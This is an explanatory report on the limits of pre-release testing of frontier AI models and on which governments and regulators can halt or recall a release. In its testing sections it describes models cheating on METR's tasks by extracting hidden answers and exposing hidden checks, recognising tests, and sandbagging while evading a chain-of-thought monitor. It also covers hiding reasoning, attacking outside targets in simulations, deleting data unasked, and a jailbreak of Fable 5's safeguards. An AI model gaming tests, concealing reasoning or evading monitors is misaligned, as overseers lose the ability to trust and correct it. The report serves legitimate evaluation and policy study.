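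Published test results can have an effect even when the developer changes nothing. UK AISI's results gave the National Cyber Security Centre a basis for its advice and let customers see a comparison that OpenAI had not published. It also matters which institute can publish. In July, after officials had reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing, some American findings still reached the public through UK AISI, which published a joint evaluation with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The institutes found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

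### Has an outside test ever stopped a release?

No published case shows that outside test findings led a developer to withhold, restrict or delay a model. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its own concerns, and UK AISI's published results supported a decision the company had already made. OpenAI had UK AISI's findings on Astra and released the model. OpenAI's twelve-day delay of GPT-5.6 shows that officials could influence a launch, but a request from the White House carries political weight that a test report lacks.

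Confidentiality makes it hard to conclude from the lack of a published case that none has occurred. A developer that gets an alarming result months before launch can retrain the model, postpone it or drop it before the public knows it exists, and the announced testing agreements don't require the developer to explain why. The public would rarely learn of such a success, but would be more likely to learn of a finding that a company ignored, after something went wrong. The public record may therefore make outside testing look less effective than it is.

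Testing could look more effective than it is, because companies have more reason to publicise a repair than a warning they overruled. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues note in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that companies usually grant deeper access under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is published. Outside readers often can't tell from the published version whether a bad result was softened or withheld.

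Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies and place the best current practice at the lowest, where assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Even a tester who knows that a release was postponed may not know whether their report was the reason.

In court, Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's safety committee, described two unexplained delays. An outside tester's findings could have prompted either delay, both or neither, so the public record could leave out a lot about the effects of outside testing.

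## What can testing before release not show?

A test before release can show that a model can do something dangerous or sometimes misbehaves, but it cannot show that the model is safe. Testers see one version of the model make a limited number of attempts, in situations they thought to set up. Customers then use it far more often, and in ways testers didn't try. Even a perfect measurement would not settle how much risk is acceptable, which developers have mostly decided for themselves.

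### Small samples and rare faults

If a model passes 10 test runs without a failure, testers still can't rule out, by the usual 95% standard, that it fails about a quarter of the time. A model that failed 26% of the time would pass all 10 runs about once in 20 tries. With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate falls to about 1%. For large samples, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs.

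The table gives the range of true rates that fit each result, assuming that the runs are independent of each other.

| Result | Example | True rates that fit the result (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | A short test with no failures | Up to about 26% |
| 0 of 300 | A longer test with no failures | Up to about 1% |
| 3 of 10 | Mythos Preview's complete attacks on UK AISI's simulated company network | About 7% to 65% |
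| 2 of 500 | Astra's simulated attacks when its instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly | About 0.05% to 1.4% |

Rare faults are much harder to find. A fault that appears in one conversation in 100,000 has about a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 test conversations. A tester would need roughly 300,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1.2 billion people each had one conversation with the model after release, the fault would occur about 12,000 times.

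Testers can partly get around this by searching for failures instead of sampling at random. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly. This can quickly find a fault that ordinary conversations would rarely reveal. But the results don't measure how often the fault occurs in normal use, so multiplying the test's failure rate by the number of users would not predict the harm.

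A developer can also replay real work on a large scale. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra redo the last step of each one while another AI model imitated the tools. A monitoring system found 34 cases of serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. "Serious" meant something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra's rate was about one in 1,600 tasks, so a test with a few hundred runs would probably have missed this misbehaviour.

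The monitor found no cases in its most severe category. Even if it misses nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 18,000. OpenAI regards the exercise as better evidence about its internal use of the model than about use by customers, who give the model different work.

More runs also can't make up for a narrow test. In its launch post for Astra, OpenAI highlighted the hacking test in which the model never attacked the planted target. Six days later, it expanded the system card's discussion of limitations to clarify that seeing no failures does not prove that the model is reliable in other settings. Repeating the test would not have shown what Astra would do in a different situation, such as the one in which UK AISI saw it attack outside targets.

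### Abilities the testers did not draw out

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or because the testers have not found the right instructions, tools or amount of time. Researchers use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's full ability. OpenAI describes its evaluations as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompts, further training or longer runs could reveal more.

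A test can miss a model's abilities if it ends too soon. OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser, with up to 64 helper agents and no expert guidance. Astra took 29 hours to produce its first working attack, so a tester who stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. That attack worked on a build that lacked some of the browser's normal protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt it to the official release.

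Refusals can also hide a model's ability. On a test of the practical knowledge needed to make biological weapons, Astra scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%.

Counting refusals this way gives a cautious upper estimate on that test. Testers can also use a version of the model that rarely refuses, such as the one METR had of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither method guarantees that testers have found the model's best performance. On one of OpenAI's protein-prediction tests, the version of Astra that rarely refuses scored 0.35, while the ordinary version scored 0.40, and OpenAI reported the higher score.

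A developer can allow for what its testers might have missed by applying strong safeguards before the evidence is conclusive. OpenAI did this when it treated Astra as "High" capability in biology, even though further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. If the model turns out to be less capable than feared, legitimate researchers will have faced unnecessary refusals.

Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, but in one task it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one that it remembered from its training. OpenAI then built a newer test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on that test, which is stronger evidence of skill than the perfect score.

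### When a model cheats

Cheating prevented METR (2026) from reliably estimating what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, as measured by its 50% time horizon. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), this is the estimated time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can run.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR defined cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task prohibited. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted unfinished work containing code to reveal the hidden checks. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public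 model in the same test setup.

| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

None of these rules solves the problem. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks most useful to METR for measuring a strong model, which is why that interval is so wide. An estimate of 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, is also far longer than the longest task in the test.

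METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI progress. METR (2025) had likewise said that it thought large risks from GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, were unlikely mainly because of its general understanding of models at the time rather than its own tests.

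METR's judgement may well have been right, and the test was still useful because it revealed a tendency to cheat that matters to anyone who gives the model unsupervised work. But a rule that allowed release only below a certain time horizon would have been useless here, because the choice of scoring method would have decided the outcome.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Apollo Research found that, at a high reasoning setting, Astra's chain of thought mentioned being in a test in 41% of samples, compared with 28% for the earlier GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 51%. These figures don't include cases where a model recognised a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought, which could also happen.

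A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use because it expects someone to grade it, or more recklessly because it thinks nothing in the simulation is real. UK AISI did not know how much Astra's suspicion that it was in a simulation explained its simulated attacks. If Astra attacked only when it correctly identified a simulation, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. But in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then attacked real targets.

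A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor reading its chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to sandbag secretly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

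Astra was following instructions in these experiments, so the experiments are not evidence that it sandbags by choice. OpenAI mentioned the problem in both its short public summary of the launch and the full system card.

Testers' main defence has been to read the model's reasoning. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's answers to a checklist gave METR more confidence that the results were not misleading. This defence weakens as models gain control over what they write in their reasoning. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra not to think about a trivia question in its chain of thought. Astra described a mug and dust floating in sunlight instead, then answered correctly.

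Better behaviour in tests can therefore be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported it, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to hide its misbehaviour. It thought an ordinary pre-release test could not settle the question, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

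Astra, released ten weeks later, misbehaved less in most of OpenAI's tests. Training may have improved it. When OpenAI excluded the replayed tasks in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious cases than GPT-5.6 Sol. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better because it recognized the tests, though either model may have recognized a test without saying so.

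### When the model changes after the test

In August 2026, OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna under the same names as the July versions, which it kept in two of its products. A customer who read METR's June report on "GPT-5.6 Sol" could therefore be using a model that METR had not tested. OpenAI ran its safety tests of the new versions at the lowest reasoning setting, on the grounds that most people use the models that way, so those tests did not cover use at higher settings.

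Repeating every test after every small change would take a lot of time, and sometimes a tester can reasonably rely on an earlier result. METR relied on its earlier work on GPT-5 when it assessed the model's successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found no changes to the model's design, training incentives or permissions that mattered for the risks it was studying, so much of its earlier reasoning still applied. It also measured the new model's time horizon, which was in line with the trend. An outsider can make this argument only if the developer discloses what it changed.

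A developer can also put an unchanged model into a new product. At the end of September, almost four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added a section to the system card about "dots", agents that run continuously on Astra. An agent that works all day has more opportunities to make a harmful mistake than a chatbot that answers one question. Testers can't measure that added risk before the model's release unless the developer already has a version of the product to give them.

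### What happens inside the company

Most tests also come too late to prevent harm from internal deployment, because staff may use a model for months before its release. Kwon and Casper argue that internal use can be riskier than a public launch. The model may have fewer safeguards, and employees can change its instructions and connect it to other company systems. The company can also keep retraining it instead of keeping to the fixed versions that customers expect. No single check of the model's inputs or outputs covers all these changes.

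These decisions also affect people outside the company. If a developer uses its best model to help build the next one, an undetected fault in the first model could influence a product that reaches the public much later.

The law has not closed this gap. Kwon and Casper found that European rules require a detailed report on a general-purpose model when a company puts it on the market, but the main document covering internal systems is a high-level framework. California's law covers internal use but doesn't define key terms such as "extensively". Kwon and Casper also describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to know what to investigate but could only get it by investigating.

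A company can at least test a model before its own staff use it. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced behaviour tests that Astra had to pass before internal use, and restricted access at first. These checks make internal use safer, but OpenAI chose the tests and judged the results.

Testing can also miss how agents behave together, because a model that behaves well alone may behave differently when it can exchange messages with hundreds of copies of itself. OpenAI placed models in a simulation with a message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI acknowledged that its measurements left out a behaviour it had already seen internally, in which agents working for the same user contacted each other.

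Most outside evaluators have worked through an API, as Charnock and colleagues point out, so they can't tell whether thieves could steal the weights or whether anyone acts on a monitoring system's alerts. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire. This is better than nothing, but it leaves METR relying on the company's account. Evaluators working inside the company could check more of this themselves.

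### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) separates two steps that people often treat as one. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk evaluation compares that estimate with criteria chosen beforehand and decides whether the risk is acceptable. For example, a company might set the goal that no single failure should cause a death. Measurements could then help show whether the company had met that goal, but not whether it was the right goal.

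Almost anyone would release the model if the fault that occurs 12,000 times among 1.2 billion users were a wrong film recommendation, but almost nobody would if it were usable help with a biological weapon. Many real cases fall between these extremes, and people who agree on the numbers can still disagree about the release because they value the model's benefits differently or because different people would bear the harm.

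OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. OpenAI decided that the first finding justified releasing Astra despite the second. It also promised not to let models become harder to monitor beyond a certain limit unless it had new ways to show that they would behave well, but the system card does not include that limit.

Outsiders had a small part in setting the standards. For three new biology tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 external experts to help choose the scores that would suggest a Critical level of ability. It called the thresholds preliminary and said that setting them was difficult. OpenAI's leadership made the final judgement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for a public launch. The system card does not describe any outside tester being asked whether the remaining risk was acceptable.

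METR came closer than most testers to giving a verdict when it judged that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. But OpenAI had written that threshold, and METR did not decide that a model below it was safe enough to sell.

The testers have acknowledged these limits. UK AISI identified abilities that could help Astra avoid monitoring but "makes no claims about the overall monitorability of the model", according to OpenAI's summary. It had not tested whether Astra evaded monitors, and it ran out of time to study the model on longer tasks with tools. METR wrote of GPT-4.5 that neither its own results nor OpenAI's were "sufficient to rule out all large-scale risks", partly because tests before release do not address internal deployment.

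In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it wrote under a confidentiality agreement, METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and said it had not changed any conclusions as a result.

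## Can any outside body stop a release or force a withdrawal today?

Outside bodies can stop a release or force a withdrawal in some circumstances. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls by letter to two Anthropic models three days after their launch, and Anthropic switched both off worldwide. The European Commission has had the legal power to restrict or withdraw general-purpose models since August 2026. In China, a company must complete a government filing before it opens a chatbot to the public.

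### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners doing defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

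At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The text quoted by News Times (2026) required the company to get a licence before transferring either model to any other country or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer suing over the order. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

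The reported trigger was a finding by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Their prompts got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's position as described by David Sacks, who said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic had refused, and that the export controls were a last resort. He compared what the jailbreak made possible to a working cyber weapon.

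Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which defenders do every day. The company later reported that every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the finding, but its claim about weaker models is specific enough that Amazon or CAISI could contradict it if it were false.

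Officials gave a different reason in the letter itself. Lutnick feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic complained that the letter included no specifics about the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

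Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk and pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does such assessments. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic is describing CAISI's view accurately, it is unclear which technical finding justified an emergency order, although even strong safeguards can have a gap worth closing.

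Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) recounts an earlier dispute over the company's effort to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. These actions are evidence of hostility, but they do not establish that hostility caused the order. The government lifted the controls within three weeks, after Anthropic had made changes, which fits a security dispute at least as well as punishment.

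#### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick partly relented and let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to organisations on an approved list and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained restricted. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the commitments that Anthropic had made in return:

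- to detect and address security risks proactively
- to cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones
- to report malicious activity to the government

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier. It blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupted harmless coding work more often. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, help from its technical staff, and computing power for tests.

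Lutnick's letter allows the Commerce Department to bring the controls back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic had already been cooperating with government testers by choice, but after June it risked losing its best models again if it refused.

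The Fable case is the closest an outside finding has publicly come to stopping a frontier model. Amazon's researchers had no power over the release, and Anthropic considered their finding minor. The finding led to a withdrawal only because a government official took it seriously and had a legal instrument available.

### What the export-control letter could do

BIS used an "is informed" letter, its way of confidentially telling one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The letter takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to invite public comment first, as it would for an ordinary new regulation. Kessler said BIS also does not need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that it seeks when deciding on a licence application. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

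Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. The first is section 744.22(b), a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

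The order applied to people inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. A French engineer working in San Francisco therefore needed to be covered by a licence.

The order restricted only foreigners' use of the two models, but it worked as a recall because Anthropic had to comply immediately and had no reliable way to tell foreign users from Americans. American businesses therefore lost access too. A similar order might have less effect on a developer that verified every customer's nationality, because that developer could keep serving Americans.

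BIS could also send such a letter before a launch, since the licence requirement applies whether or not the model is already on sale. That would block a worldwide release, and also an American one if the company couldn't tell which users the requirement covered. It would have much less effect on a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the export rules exempt software that has been widely disseminated.

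#### Was the order lawful?

The answer depends mainly on whether using a hosted model counts as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never receives the weights or the source code. In advisory opinions published in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown, these opinions were still on the bureau's website when BIS issued the letter. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend the export laws to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

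One plausible government reply is that access can transfer some of a model's abilities, because a foreign company can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a rival on the answers, a process called distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the deemed export rule does not cover finished programs, so the possibility of extracting something valuable has not been enough to make access a "release" of technology.

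The other reply is that the model's answers may themselves be controlled technology. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use certain restricted items, which could include instructions for building hacking tools. Rozenshtein thinks this arguably covers some of a model's outputs. The argument supports controlling dangerous answers better than it supports barring all foreigners from the whole model, unless the safeguards are too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The legal question therefore depends again on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

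No court has decided whether the Commerce Department exceeded its authority. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that it had. The company dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

Four members of the House, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 law sets out for emerging technology, and whether other models with similar abilities would be treated the same way.

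Export law has changed since then, but these points remain unsettled. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November formally removed a Biden-era control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The administration had already said it would not enforce that control. BIS would probably need another company-specific letter, or a new rule, to act against a model again.

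### GPT-5.6 and the "voluntary" request

The limited launch of GPT-5.6 began with a request from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The request became public on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

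OpenAI agreed to the limit and told the government which partners would get the model first. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had accepted the limit because it saw this as the strongest route to a broad launch within weeks.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration then gave a "green light" for the public launch, which OpenAI scheduled for 9 July. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope belonged entirely to the companies.

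The official was right about the law. The two White House offices made a request, and nobody has identified a statute that would have required OpenAI to comply. But OpenAI held back its public launch, so the request had much the same effect as a legal power to impose a short delay.

### Is this "de facto licensing"?

Critics of different political leanings say the administration has created a licensing system without calling it one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours technological development, argued in a 26 June post that the supposedly voluntary testing order had become an involuntary approval regime. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 as confirmation. The left-leaning Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to set limits on any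 such power.

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement. Just Security, a law and policy publication, adds that the administration could not lawfully have created one by executive order without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked a permit scheme that lacked it.

That legal protection may not help a company much in practice. A developer that goes to court can lose customers while it waits for a ruling. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the June order but complied and negotiated, and the one known lawsuit ended before a judge ruled on the order. The government can therefore pressure a developer for several weeks with a power it might eventually lose in court.

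Kessler's July testimony is the best evidence for the critics. A congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler, who runs export controls, replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the pathway in the June order. His answer linked a voluntary programme to a compulsory power. OpenAI had already agreed to the GPT-5.6 request, so the remark does not prove why it complied, but later developers have to take it into account.

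"Licensing" still overstates how organised the arrangement is. Under normal licensing, a company applies for permission, an authority judges the application against stated criteria, and selling without a licence is an offence. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without permission and broke no known rule. The White House has not publicly acknowledged any power to approve launches. The Commerce Department has publicly used the export power against one developer, but the public does not know how many other requests officials have made.

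"Voluntary" is also misleading, because a company can decline to take part but knows what happened to Anthropic and what Kessler said. The government has something like an uncertain recall power that it can use to make its requests hard to refuse. In one respect this is tougher on companies than licensing, because a licence applicant at least knows what it has to prove and whom it can appeal to.

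### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives an outside authority the power to force a model's withdrawal. Companies do not need the European Commission's approval to launch a general-purpose model, but they have to meet continuing duties, and those with the most capable models have extra ones. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", meaning that its abilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

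These duties began to apply in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, acting through the AI Office. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An enforcement case could go through these steps:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission asks the developer for documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, the AI Office evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may do this if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists.
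3. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers adequate commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.
4. Under Article 93, the Commission can require the developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds access or ignores a required measure.

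The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million, far above California's cap.

The Commission can act under Article 93 without showing that a model has already hurt anyone, but any measure must be "necessary and appropriate". It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has also raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal does not repeat that condition, but EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so it would be hard to defend removing a model on weaker evidence than the Commission needs to demand a new safeguard. The developer normally has a right to respond before the Commission acts, and can challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

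This is mainly a recall power. The Commission can find out about a model before release, because Article 52 requires developers to notify it within two weeks of meeting the computing threshold or learning that they will meet it. But the article does not require them to wait for an answer. An order would cover only the EU market, so a company could leave Europe and keep selling elsewhere. The American order had a wider effect. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called it a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to develop its own AI.

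The Commission does not appear to have ordered any developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model under Article 93. The power is a few months old, and a case that began with document requests could take longer than that without becoming public. The power's deterrent effect is hard to judge until the Commission uses it or a developer tests whether it will.

#### Data protection law

European regulators had already interrupted AI products under an older law. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it after making changes. Later that year Google postponed the European launch of its Bard chatbot after Ireland's regulator said it had not received enough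 information about privacy.

The UK's Information Commissioner has a similar power to order a company to stop processing personal data, which is probably the nearest thing Britain has to a recall power over a widely used chatbot. But the power depends on whether personal data was mishandled, however harmless or dangerous the model is, so the Commissioner might have no case against a dangerous model that handled data properly.

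### China's filing system

China has the clearest requirement for official clearance before a public launch. Its 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. Regulators have interpreted this to cover most general chatbots.

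The provider tests its own service or hires someone to do so. It then sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. It also submits documents such as its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials can ask for changes and try the service themselves. The provincial office then passes the file to the national regulator, which publishes lists of the services that have completed the process.

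Chinese regulators can hold up a launch by not accepting a company's filing. Although the word "filing" suggests a simple notification, in practice a covered service has to complete the process before it opens to the public. Baidu presented its Ernie Bot in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, when the first group of companies received clearance.

The assessment mostly examines content. A technical standard issued in 2024 lists 31 risks, including content that undermines the state or "core socialist values", discrimination, and violations of privacy or intellectual property. Testers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard also calls for 500 questions that the model should refuse, with a refusal rate of at least 95%, and 500 that it should answer, with a refusal rate of no more than 5%. Providers must also check samples of their training data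 for illegal material.

Such tests can catch a chatbot that gives forbidden political answers or refuses too many questions, but they are little help in judging whether a model can break into computer networks or resist monitoring. The *Interim Measures* also exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in China, so a developer could use a powerful model internally without this clearance. China's system shows that a government can require clearance for hundreds of AI services, but it was built to control the content those services give the public, so it provides little evidence about vetting models for dangerous capabilities.

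### Courts, the FTC and state attorneys general

An American court can order a company to stop offering a product, but only after someone brings a case. To get an early injunction, a plaintiff generally has to show that they are likely to win, that waiting would cause harm that money could not repair, and that the order would serve the public interest. This would be difficult to show before a launch, when the harm is still a prediction and the company holds the evidence.

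The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A developer that falsely claimed to have run safety tests would be an obvious target. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The FTC has used these powers against AI products in two cases, neither involving a frontier model. In 2021 it required the photo app Everalbum to delete facial-recognition models built from users' pictures, and in 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security.

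State attorneys general can bring similar cases under consumer protection law, enforce the new frontier AI statutes, and use criminal law. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, reported that Florida had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the first of any AI company. A prosecution could punish a company without removing its model from sale. When OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general of California and Delaware also secured terms that protect its safety committee's power to halt a release.

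| Body | Power | Before or after release? | Test it applies | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | Require a licence for foreign access to a model | Either; used after release | Unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence; interim control of emerging technology | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026; no court has ruled on its legality |
| White House offices | Ask a developer to limit a launch, with no known legal power to compel it | Before general release | Security concerns, with no published standard | GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
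| European Commission | Evaluate a model; require changes, restriction, withdrawal or recall; impose fines | Mainly after release | Measures must be "necessary and appropriate"; ordering risk reduction also needs a serious, substantiated concern | No known restriction or withdrawal order |
| European and UK data protection authorities | Stop the processing of personal data | Mainly after release; can also delay a launch | Compliance with data protection law | Italy interrupted ChatGPT in 2023; Google postponed Bard after Irish concerns |
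| Cyberspace Administration of China | Withhold the filing that a public service needs | Before public launch | Mostly content, training data and refusals | Hundreds of services have completed the filing |
| US courts | Order a company to stop, or overturn a government order | Mainly after release | Depends on the claim; early injunctions need likely success and irreparable harm | No known order blocking a frontier release |
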